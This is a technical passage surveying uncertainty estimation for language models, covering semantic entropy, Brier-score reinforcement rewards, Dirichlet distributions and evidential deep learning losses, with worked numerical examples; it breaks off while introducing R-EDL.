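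On multiple-choice questions, the credal rule committed to one answer in 73–91% of cases across three models, and 89–98% of those answers were right. When the researchers replaced the passages in CoQA with wrong ones, the rule committed to an answer on 4–8% of questions, down from 31–48%. The rule has no threshold to tune, but the choice of adapters has a similar effect, because adding an adapter can only widen the intervals. A developer can also set a penalty of κ points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a right one. The system then commits when the lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). For a penalty of 3 points, this threshold is 0.75, the same as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose.

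However, all five adapters share one frozen model, and Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that its pretraining errors can persist even when every adapter agrees. For example, if the model learned in pretraining that Sydney is the capital of Australia, briefly fine-tuning each of the five adapters on other questions may not correct the error.

### Semantic entropy

Instead of varying the weights, one can ask the same model the same question repeatedly. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures how much the answers differ in meaning:

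1. Sample several answers to the question, often about ten.
2. For each pair of answers, use a second model to check whether each one implies the other. If both do, put them in the same group.
3. Estimate the probability pᵢ of each group, by adding up the probabilities of its answers or by counting them.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If six answers out of ten mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean Canberra but each is worded differently, it is zero, whereas the entropy over the exact strings would be 2.30. The counting version needs only the model's text, so it works on commercial models. It requires ten generations and up to 90 checks by the second model, because ten answers form 45 pairs and each pair is checked in both directions. The score has no fixed relation to accuracy, so a developer who wants a probability still has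 to use labelled answers to fit a mapping from scores to probabilities.

If the model answers Sydney all ten times, semantic entropy is also zero. The method can detect wrong answers that change from one sample to the next, but not errors the model makes consistently.

Its advantage over scores that need less computation can be small. In tests by Goloburda and colleagues, it scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer, compared with 0.580 for the probability of a single answer, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal.

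Longer answers are also harder to group, since two explanations can reach the same conclusion without each implying everything in the other. In *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) avoid grouping by converting ten answers into vectors of equal length and measuring how closely the vectors point in the same direction. They report that this matches or exceeds semantic entropy on short text questions and does better on science questions with images, where the models had to explain their choices. However, their test of correctness on the text questions was very lenient, since an answer counted as right if its word-overlap score with the reference exceeded 0.1.

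### What agreement can and can't reveal

The noble gas example in the previous section showed that a spread of answers can mean either ignorance or a question with several right answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, turn this into a general result. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with a true distribution, p*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

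cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the true answers, which is the aleatoric uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and is the paper's definition of epistemic uncertainty.

When a question has only one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −log p(right answer). High entropy in the model's answers then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if no answer has a probability above 0.5, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.5, and the epistemic part is at least 0.69. Low entropy does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because the model might give a wrong answer a high probability. But if the model's average loss is small and it is often confident, such errors can't be very common. This explains why semantic entropy works on ordinary trivia tests.

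The guarantee no longer holds when several answers are right. If a model splits its probability evenly among six gases, its epistemic uncertainty is zero when all six are equally valid answers but log 6, or 1.79, when only one is right. No formula that uses only the model's distribution can distinguish the two cases.

An ensemble doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The usual measure of disagreement among its members is mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If six models each assign all their probability to a different gas, mutual information is at its maximum, even though the average prediction matches the true distribution exactly.

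To test this on real questions, the researchers estimated p* by counting how often each valid answer appears with the question's subject in Wikipedia. For "one essential component of the fire triangle", heat, fuel and oxygen occurred 31, 32 and 25 times, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They produced 468 ambiguous questions from one existing data set and 2,553 from another. They measured how often each score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty; random ranking would score 0.5. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73–0.91 on ordinary trivia, 0.52–0.59 on the smaller ambiguous set and 0.57–0.67 on the larger one. The mutual information of a three-model ensemble fell from 0.85–0.87 to about 0.5 on the smaller set.

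The mathematical result holds, but the experiment sets a stricter target than most users need. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to oxygen and splits the rest between heat and fuel. All three answers are correct, but the model's epistemic uncertainty is about 2.2, the same as on a question with one correct answer to which it assigned a probability of only 0.11. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach the Wikipedia frequencies as their training data grow. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, so the choice of collection matters less than the decision to use frequencies.

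Goloburda and colleagues accepted any valid answer as correct and found a smaller decline. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.589 to 0.429 on questions with several valid answers, and to 0.444 on a mix of ordinary questions and questions lacking key context. Semantic entropy was therefore less useful for deciding which answers to discard, but it stayed well above chance.

Tomov and colleagues conclude that researchers should train models to represent uncertainty, and mention evidential deep learning as an example of such training in ordinary classification. Their impossibility result does not cover methods that output an additional quantity, such as a total concentration, but this does not show that the quantity contains the missing information.

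*Position* makes a broader criticism, that most uncertainty methods for language models amount to unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy groups answers explicitly. Graph-based methods estimate the number of groups from a matrix of similarities between answers. P(True), according to the paper, relies on clusters in the model's internal activations. Clustering can show that answers belong together but not that they are true, so none of these methods can detect a "confident hallucination", a false answer that the model gives consistently.

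The methods also differ in which questions they score as most uncertain. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the paper compared the 10% of questions that each method scored as most uncertain. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) had a Jaccard similarity of 0.08 (the number of shared questions divided by the number of distinct questions across both lists). This means they shared only about 15% of their questions, compared with about 10% for two random lists.

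One objection the paper considers is that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, so a faithful measure should report high confidence in a falsehood the model has learned. The paper replies that such a measure doesn't protect users, and that researchers already judge these methods by whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. A second objection is that agreement predicts correctness well in practice. The paper replies that easy cases dominate the averages and that the dangerous errors are the ones a model makes consistently. It therefore recommends measuring how many errors a method catches when it raises false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers.

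Both replies are reasonable, but agreement between answers is still useful. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, and two scores based on similarity between answers did best overall. One was EigV, a graph-based score that *Position* uses as an example of clustering. If labelled data show that unanimous answers are right 90% of the time, a developer can also assign them a confidence of 0.9. That confidence is well calibrated on similar questions, although it doesn't show which 10% of the answers are wrong. Calling these methods "clustering" adds little to this argument, because any score that depends only on what the model has learned may miss a falsehood the model has learned thoroughly. *Position* exempts methods that train on correctness labels.

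### Training a model to report its confidence

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards pushes a model towards certainty, as the previous section showed. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model reasons about the question, writes an answer and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

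c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, where the reward averages p². For p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states a confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 if it states a confidence of 1. Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

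Not all other proper scoring rules have this second property. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, a model that gave an answer certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, would receive a reward of 0. A model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and reported 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The reward would therefore favour deliberate errors, so the method needs a scoring rule with a bounded penalty.

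The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table shows the results on these questions and the averages on six other data sets, including ones on trivia, mathematics and science.

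| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

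With the right-or-wrong reward, ECE equals the error rate and AUROC is at chance, as expected when a model's confidence is always close to 100%. Adding the Brier term corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy. With the Brier term, ECE on the other data sets was much lower than with ordinary training but still seven times as high as on HotpotQA, so calibration transferred only partly.

The comparison omits rescaling the average probability of the answer tokens, which takes little compute. Without rescaling, this average had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA but an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the new method's. Rescaling might have removed much of that calibration error without any reinforcement learning, though on the other six data sets the token probabilities ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.60.

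The method needs access to the weights, questions whose answers software can check, and a full run of reinforcement learning. After training, the only overhead per answer is the text in which the model assesses its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

Krishnan and colleagues change the fine-tuning loss, so their method affects token probabilities and not a written percentage. At each position, training compares the model's most probable token with the reference text. Let P be that token's probability and H the entropy of the whole token distribution. The loss is −P log(tanh H) for a wrong token and −(1 − P) log(1 − tanh H) for a correct one, where tanh maps the entropy to the range 0 to 1. This penalizes confident errors much more than uncertain ones. A wrong token with P = 0.9 and H = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69,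 while one with P = 0.3 and H = 2 has a loss of only 0.01. The training uses a LoRA adapter with less than 1% of the model's parameters, and generating answers takes no more compute than after ordinary fine-tuning.

With this loss, the AUROC of semantic entropy for detecting wrong answers from Llama-2-7B was 0.774 on CoQA, compared with 0.689 after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference on TriviaQA was much smaller, 0.842 compared with 0.837. Both AUROC and the rank correlation in the paper's calibration analysis measure discrimination. The loss also rewards discrimination, since it approaches zero when the model is certain of every correct token and highly uncertain about every wrong one. Good calibration alone doesn't require this.

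## The Dirichlet distribution: a probability and the evidence behind it

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to answers A to D of a question. Its training data may have contained a hundred similar questions, with A right in about 70% of them. Or it may have contained only a handful, so that a few more examples could have changed the probabilities considerably. The probabilities are the same in both cases, but a Dirichlet distribution with those probabilities as its mean also includes a measure of how much evidence supports them.

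### The formula

Let p be a vector of probabilities for K options, which sum to one. A Dirichlet distribution gives every such vector a density:

Dir(p; α) = [Γ(α₀) / Πₖ Γ(αₖ)] · Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1)

Each option has a positive parameter αₖ, and the total concentration α₀ is their sum. Π denotes a product over the options. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for any positive whole number n. The part in square brackets only scales the density so that it integrates to one.

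Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) is one distribution with the right mean for the question above. The exponents for B, C and D are zero, so the density is 504 · p₁⁶, which rises with the probability of A. If all four parameters are 1, the density is 6 everywhere, so no probability vector is more likely than any other.

The mean probability of option k is

p̄ₖ = αₖ / α₀

Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) and Dir(70, 10, 10, 10) therefore both give A a probability of 0.7. They differ in spread, because the variance of pₖ is p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (α₀ + 1). The standard deviation of A's probability is 0.14 in the first and 0.05 in the second. In the first, 95% of the probability lies between 0.40 and 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.79 in the second.

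Evidential methods usually summarize the spread by the uncertainty mass:

u = K / α₀

With four options, this is 0.40 for Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) and 0.04 for Dir(70, 10, 10, 10).

### Reading the parameters as counts

The parameters behave like counts when someone uses a Dirichlet distribution to estimate unknown probabilities from observed labels. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of these methods, give the derivation. Start with Dir(α) and observe each option k a total of Nₖ times. The probability of those observations is proportional to Πₖ pₖ^Nₖ. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the starting density:

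Πₖ pₖ^Nₖ · Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ − 1) = Πₖ pₖ^(αₖ + Nₖ − 1)

The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters αₖ + Nₖ. Each observation adds 1 to the parameter of the option observed.

Six observations of A change Dir(1, 1, 1, 1) to Dir(7, 1, 1, 1). Reaching Dir(70, 10, 10, 10) from the same starting point takes 96 observations, 69 of A and nine of each other option. A further observation has much less effect on the second distribution. If the next label is B, the mean probability of A falls from 0.70 to 0.64 under the first distribution but only to 0.69 under the second.

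For each option, an evidential classifier computes a non-negative number eₖ from the input, called the evidence, and treats it as a count of labels, though it need not be a whole number. No labels are actually counted for the question, which is usually new. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, suggest that "observation" might be a clearer word, because in Bayesian statistics "evidence" already means the probability of the data under a model. But "observation" could also mislead, because the network's output resembles a real count only if training makes it do so, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

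### Belief masses that leave room for "I don't know"

The uncertainty mass comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a framework for reasoning with incomplete evidence. Ordinary probability theory divides a total of 1 among individual outcomes, while Dempster–Shafer theory can also assign some of that total to sets of outcomes. The uncertainty mass is the part assigned to the set of all outcomes, so it doesn't favor any one of them. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from this theory, connects such assignments to Dirichlet distributions.

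Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, used this connection to build a classifier. They set αₖ = eₖ + 1 and define a belief mass for each option beside the uncertainty mass:

bₖ = eₖ / α₀  and  u = K / α₀

Since α₀ is the total evidence plus K, the belief masses and the uncertainty mass sum to one. For Dir(7, 1, 1, 1), A has a belief mass of 0.6, the other options have none, and the remaining 0.4 is uncertainty mass. For Dir(70, 10, 10, 10), the belief masses are 0.69, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, and the uncertainty mass is 0.04. Adding an equal share of the uncertainty mass to each option's belief mass gives the option's mean probability. For A, this is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 in the first case and 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.7 in the second.

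The equal division is a choice. In subjective logic, each option has a base rate aₖ, which is its probability before any evidence arrives, and a prior weight W determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh the base rates:

αₖ = eₖ + aₖW  and  u = W / (Σₖ eₖ + W)

Sensoy and colleagues use equal base rates and set W to the number of options, which produces the "+ 1" in each parameter. Gao and colleagues point out that subjective logic doesn't require this value of W. The choice affects confidence as well as uncertainty. With six units of evidence for A and W = 4, A has a probability of 0.70. Lowering W to 2 changes the parameters to 6.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the probability of A rises to 0.81 and the uncertainty mass is 0.25. For Dir(70, 10, 10, 10), which has 96 units of evidence, the same change raises A's probability only from 0.70 to 0.71. Adjusting W therefore also changes calibration,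 mostly on inputs with little evidence.

Setting W to the number of options also makes uncertainty masses hard to compare between questions. Six units of evidence for one answer leave an uncertainty mass of 0.25 if there are two options and 0.625 if there are ten. This matters for language models, where the options may be two labels, four answer letters or the whole vocabulary. *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) uses the formulas of Sensoy and colleagues, with each possible answer token as an option.

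Dempster–Shafer theory can also represent partial knowledge that this version cannot. If a model has ruled out C and D but has no basis for choosing between A and B, the theory allows it to assign belief to the set {A, B}. The ordinary evidential classifier assigns belief only to single options and to the full set, so it has to give A and B separate evidence. Dir(20, 20, 1, 1) could then mean either that the model can't distinguish A from B or that each is right about half the time. Gao and colleagues describe an extension that adds parameters for sets of options, but most evidential methods don't use it.

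### Splitting the entropy

A second way to summarize a Dirichlet distribution splits its uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Imagine drawing a probability vector p from the distribution and then drawing an answer from p. Before either draw, the entropy of the answer depends only on the mean:

total entropy = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

For both example distributions, this is 0.940 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. If someone revealed p, the remaining entropy would be −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. Its average over the Dirichlet distribution is the expected entropy. It measures the uncertainty that would remain if the true probabilities were known, so it serves as the aleatoric part. The difference between the two is the mutual information between the answer and p. Because the average of pₖ is p̄ₖ, the difference simplifies:

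total entropy − expected entropy = E[Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / p̄ₖ)] = E[KL(p ‖ p̄)]

Mutual information is therefore the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the possible probability vectors and their mean. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the Dirichlet distribution puts all its weight on one vector. It serves as the epistemic part of the uncertainty because more observations would narrow the distribution and bring mutual information towards zero.

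The appendix to Malinin and Gales (2018), *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, derives a formula for the expected entropy that needs no sampling. Multiplying the Dirichlet density by pₖ gives p̄ₖ times another Dirichlet density, in which αₖ is larger by 1. The average of ln pₖ under this new distribution is a standard result, ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. Adding up the options gives

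expected entropy = −Σₖ p̄ₖ [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

For whole-number parameters, ψ(n + 1) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n minus a constant that cancels out of the expected entropy. The sum is 2.929 for n = 10, 2.593 for n = 7 and 1 for n = 1, so the expected entropy of Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) is 2.929 − 0.7 × 2.593 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.814. The table also includes two distributions that give every option a probability of 0.25.

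| Distribution | Probability of A | Uncertainty mass | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.940 | 0.814 | 0.126 |
| Dir(70, 10, 10, 10) | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.015 |
| Dir(1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.386 | 1.083 | 0.303 |
| Dir(25, 25, 25, 25) | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.386 | 1.371 | 0.015 |

The last two rows distinguish a model with no information from one that has learned that each option is right a quarter of the time. The ability to make this distinction is the main attraction of the Dirichlet approach over softmax probabilities.

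However, the split gives an odd result when there is no evidence. Dir(1, 1, 1, 1) represents complete ignorance, yet the formula classes 78% of its uncertainty (1.083 of 1.386 nats) as aleatoric. Ulmer and colleagues report Eyke Hüllermeier's criticism that a model early in training is also very unsure how much aleatoric uncertainty there is, so an average over all the possibilities is a poor estimate of it. The expected entropy becomes a reasonable estimate only once the total concentration is high.

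Mutual information also adds less to the uncertainty mass than its derivation might suggest. Expanding the KL divergence around the mean shows that, when the distribution is narrow, mutual information is approximately

(K − 1) / (2(α₀ + 1))

This gives 0.136 for the first row and 0.015 for the second, close to the exact values. For a fixed number of options, both measures therefore depend mainly on the total concentration and usually rank inputs in much the same order. They can diverge when parameters fall below 1, but the "+ 1" in Sensoy and colleagues' formula keeps every parameter at 1 or above.

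### From ensembles to a single network

Malinin and Gales introduced the idea as a way to get what an ensemble provides with less computation. Each network in an ensemble predicts a probability vector for an input. These vectors are close together if the networks agree, and they should spread out on an unfamiliar input, but it's hard to choose the networks so that this happens. They proposed training one network, a Prior Network, to output the parameters of a distribution over probability vectors that behaves the same way. The distribution should be narrow and near one option for a clear input, narrow and central for an ambiguous one, and flat for an unfamiliar one.

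They also showed why ordinary training doesn't produce this behaviour. If αₖ = exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit, the mean of the Dirichlet distribution is exactly the softmax probability, so any ordinary classifier can be read as a Dirichlet network. But adding 2.3 to every logit multiplies every parameter by about ten, turning Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) into Dir(70, 10, 10, 10), without changing the softmax probabilities or the cross-entropy loss. That loss therefore doesn't determine the total concentration. Malinin and Gales changed the training objective so that the network also learned to output a flat distribution for a second set of examples, which stood in for unfamiliar inputs.

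A few months later, Sensoy and colleagues published a method based on subjective logic, which they called evidential deep learning. They replaced the softmax with a function that outputs non-negative evidence, and trained the network without a set of unfamiliar examples. To illustrate the method, they gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2 and later as a 5, often with high probability. The evidential network's class probabilities fell sharply after about 50 degrees, and its uncertainty mass rose.

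The two methods are similar enough that *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) treats the second as a kind of Prior Network. It also notes that such networks typically predict less accurately than an ensemble, since they only match a single ordinary model. Copying the spread of an ensemble doesn't reproduce the accuracy that comes from averaging its members.

In their survey, Ulmer and colleagues used measurements of three iris species to compare an evidential network with an ensemble of 50 networks and with 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. For a flower unlike any in the data, most predictions from the ensemble and from dropout favoured two species, while the evidential network's distribution was almost flat. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the evidential network's distribution was concentrated between those two. This is the intended behaviour, but the comparison covers only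 three test points in a small data set, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that ordinary training does not reward this behaviour in Dirichlet networks.

Malinin and Gales distinguish uncertainty about a network's weights from distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between the input and the training data. The spread of the Dirichlet distribution represents distributional uncertainty, although later work often calls it epistemic uncertainty without making the distinction. A single network uses one set of weights to produce both the probabilities and the spread, so an error in the weights can affect both.

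### What the second number adds to calibration

Calibration depends only on the mean. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, give a definition that covers all the options, not just the most likely one. A classifier is calibrated if, for every probability vector q it outputs and every option k,

P(answer is k | prediction = q) = qₖ

For an evidential classifier, q is the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, so the total concentration doesn't appear in the definition of calibration. Multiplying every parameter by ten on every question would reduce the uncertainty masses by a factor of ten but leave accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score unchanged. In that sense, Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) and Dir(70, 10, 10, 10) are equally well calibrated.

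The total concentration can still help to correct the mean. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, always with a confidence of 0.7, and gets 140 right, so its ECE is zero. Now suppose the total concentration is low for 100 of the answers, of which 55 are right, and high for the other 100, of which 85 are right. A developer who discovers this on labelled data can change the confidences to 0.55 and 0.85. On questions like these, that lowers the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.188 and raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.68. If 70 answers in each group were right instead, the total concentration would contain no information about correctness, so it couldn't improve the confidences.

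The amount of evidence can also guide what a system does next. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 3 for a wrong one, an answer with a probability of 0.7 has an expected score of −0.2. The system should decline to answer under either distribution, because the expected score depends only on the mean. But if the system can look up a source or pass the question to a person, Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) gives it more reason to do so, since a little new information could change the probabilities considerably. A developer may also decide to flag all inputs with little evidence because their stated probabilities seem the least trustworthy. That makes sense only if probabilities based on little evidence are in fact less reliable, which the developer would need to test separately.

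The uncertainty mass is not the probability of error. If the mean is right, answer A has a 30% chance of being wrong under both distributions, but the uncertainty mass is 40% in one case and 4% in the other. A user who read the 4% as the risk of a mistake would badly underestimate that risk.

Malinin and Gales found a similar difference in tests on images, where they compared the highest class probability, the ordinary confidence score, with differential entropy, a measure of spread computed from the Dirichlet density. The highest probability was better at detecting misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it had an AUPR of 0.527, compared with 0.455 for differential entropy. On handwritten digits, the figures were 0.436 and 0.255. Differential entropy was more useful for separating digits from characters in other alphabets when the researchers added heavy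 noise to the images, with an AUROC of 0.998.

In the same noisy test, the Prior Network's mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.22, far worse than chance. A plausible reason is that parameters below 1 push the weight of the distribution towards vectors that give one option nearly all the probability, without settling which option. Such a distribution has high mutual information but low differential entropy, so it counts as uncertain by the first measure and certain by the second. Claims about a Dirichlet network's "uncertainty" should therefore specify the measure.

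Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, apply the entropy split to a language model that classifies text, using the same formulas for the aleatoric and epistemic parts. They obtain each Dirichlet parameter by applying a smooth non-negative function to a logit and adding 1.

### Dirichlet calibration

Kull and colleagues designed Dirichlet calibration to correct the probabilities of a trained classifier, as temperature scaling does. Its Dirichlet distributions describe how predictions vary across many questions, not how much evidence supports a single prediction.

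The method starts with labelled questions from outside the training data and groups them by their correct option. It assumes that the classifier's probability vectors follow one Dirichlet distribution when A is correct, another when B is correct, and so on. For a new prediction q, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each option is correct. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is a constant plus a weighted sum of the terms ln qₖ, so the calculation reduces to

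corrected probabilities = softmax(W ln q + c)

Here W is a K × K matrix of weights (not the prior weight above) and c is a vector of K constants. Fitting them directly by minimizing NLL avoids estimating the Dirichlet distributions first. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has 1/T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and c is zero.

Dirichlet calibration has 20 adjustable numbers for four options, while temperature scaling has one, so it can correct a model that chooses option A too often, which a single temperature can't do. For 100 classes, Dirichlet calibration has 10,100 adjustable numbers, so Kull and colleagues add a penalty to discourage overfitting. For one image classifier, they found that temperature scaling left small gaps between confidence and accuracy overall but larger errors for particular classes. Dirichlet calibration reduced the average calibration error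 across classes from 0.186 to 0.180. It still outputs a single probability vector, with no total concentration or uncertainty mass, and two questions with the same original probabilities always receive the same corrected ones.

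## Learning evidence from labelled examples

Evidential fine-tuning trains a language model to output evidence for each option, usually from the same labelled questions as ordinary fine-tuning.

Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, describe their work as the first to use evidential uncertainty to detect unfamiliar text. A classifier of restaurant reviews, for example, should find plenty of conflicting evidence in a review that mixes praise and complaints, but no evidence in a sentence about deep learning. Like Malinin and Gales, they trained on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, in this case texts from unrelated data sets and distorted versions of the training texts. They added terms to the loss that raise the uncertainty mass on these stand-ins and lower it on the training texts. Using sentences made of random words as stand-ins didn't help. The methods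 described below for larger language models use no stand-ins and learn evidence from labels alone.

### From option logits to a Dirichlet distribution

Li and colleagues apply evidential deep learning (EDL) to multiple-choice questions. The model reads a question with its options, and the software takes the next-token logits for the option letters. The softplus function turns each logit zₖ into non-negative evidence:

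eₖ = ln(1 + exp(zₖ))

Softplus is close to zero for very negative logits and close to zₖ for large positive ones. Adding 1 to the evidence gives the Dirichlet parameter αₖ, and dividing αₖ by the total concentration α₀ gives the option's probability. The table shows the calculation for four logits, with the softmax probabilities for comparison.

| Option | Logit | Softmax probability | Evidence | Dirichlet parameter | Dirichlet mean |
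|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.990 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 0.568 |
| B | 1 | 0.007 | 1.31 | 2.31 | 0.188 |
| C | 0 | 0.002 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.137 |
| D | −1 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.107 |

The same logits give A a confidence of 0.99 with softmax but 0.57 with the evidential formula, mainly because softplus grows much more slowly than the exponential function. The evidential formula also gives an uncertainty mass of 0.32. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it lowers the evidential confidence in A to 0.34 and the uncertainty mass to 0.08. Because the overall level of the logits affects the evidential results, fine-tuning has to teach the model to set it.

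### The loss and the penalty on wrong options

Let yₖ be 1 for the labelled option and 0 for the others. The usual loss, from Sensoy and colleagues, is the average squared error between these labels and a probability vector drawn from the Dirichlet distribution:

loss = Σₖ (yₖ − p̄ₖ)² + Σₖ p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ) / (α₀ + 1)

The first sum measures how far the mean probabilities are from the label, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. If A is the labelled option, Dir(7, 1, 1, 1) has a squared error of 0.12 and a variance of 0.044, for a total of 0.164. Dir(70, 10, 10, 10) has the same squared error but a variance of 0.005, for a total of 0.125. The loss is therefore lower for the tighter distribution, even though its mean probabilities are the same. It is also lower if the label is B, with totals of 1.364 and 1.325.

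A separate penalty discourages evidence for wrong options. It is the KL divergence between the predicted distribution, with the labelled option's parameter set to 1, and the flat distribution, Dir(1, 1, 1, 1). For Dir(7, 1, 1, 1), the penalty is zero if the label is A and 2.16 if the label is B. Gao and colleagues give the standard schedule, in which the penalty's weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

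Sensoy and colleagues introduced the penalty so that evidence would shrink when the network can't classify an example correctly. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, object that it affects every example. They give the example of a badly written 3 that looks partly like an 8, where a good classifier should find some evidence for both digits. The penalty for Dir(70, 10, 10, 10) is 2.98 when A is the correct answer, even though nine units of evidence for each alternative may be reasonable.

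### Why the evidence keeps growing

Neither part of the loss sets an upper limit on evidence for the labelled option. The table shows the effect of increasing this evidence in a four-option question where the other options have none.

| Evidence for the labelled option | Confidence | Squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.700 | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
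| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.000012 | 0.000006 |

Both quantities approach zero but never reach it, so more evidence always lowers the loss. The penalty on wrong options ignores the labelled option, so it is zero in every row. Cross-entropy fine-tuning has the same problem. In evidential training, the problem also makes it harder to interpret evidence as a count, because repeated training on the same labelled question can raise the network's evidence each time.

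Chen and colleagues attribute the push towards infinite evidence to the variance term in the loss, so they delete it. However, the squared error also pushes evidence towards infinity. When evidence is large, the variance is about half the squared error, so deleting it reduces the pressure by only about a third. Their measurements on small photographs from CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Without the penalty on wrong options, the average evidence for the target class was 1,123 units with the standard loss and 830 with their version. On unfamiliar images, the total evidence was still 471 and 302 units, respectively.

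### I-EDL and R-EDL

*Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses ambiguous examples that have only one label. An image of a cat and a dog might be labelled "cat", and the standard loss then suppresses the evidence for "dog". The paper's method, I-EDL, multiplies each option's share of the loss by ψ′(αₖ), where ψ′ is the trigamma function, the derivative of the digamma function. This weight is 1.64 when αₖ is 1 and 0.15 when αₖ is 7, so errors count less for options that already have evidence.

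The weights come from Fisher information, which measures how much one can learn about the distribution's parameters from a probability vector drawn from it. I-EDL also subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of the Fisher information matrix's determinant from the loss. The determinant shrinks as evidence grows, so this term penalizes excess evidence. The best amount of evidence is finite because the penalty keeps rising while the possible reduction in the rest of the loss shrinks to zero. When Deng and colleagues tested the method on images, with five training images per class, the AUPR for detecting unfamiliar birds from the total concentration rose from 0.765 to 0.825.

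R-EDL, which Chen, Gao and Xu published earlier in 2024, deletes the variance term and replaces the "+ 1" by an adjustable number λ:

αₖ = eₖ + λ

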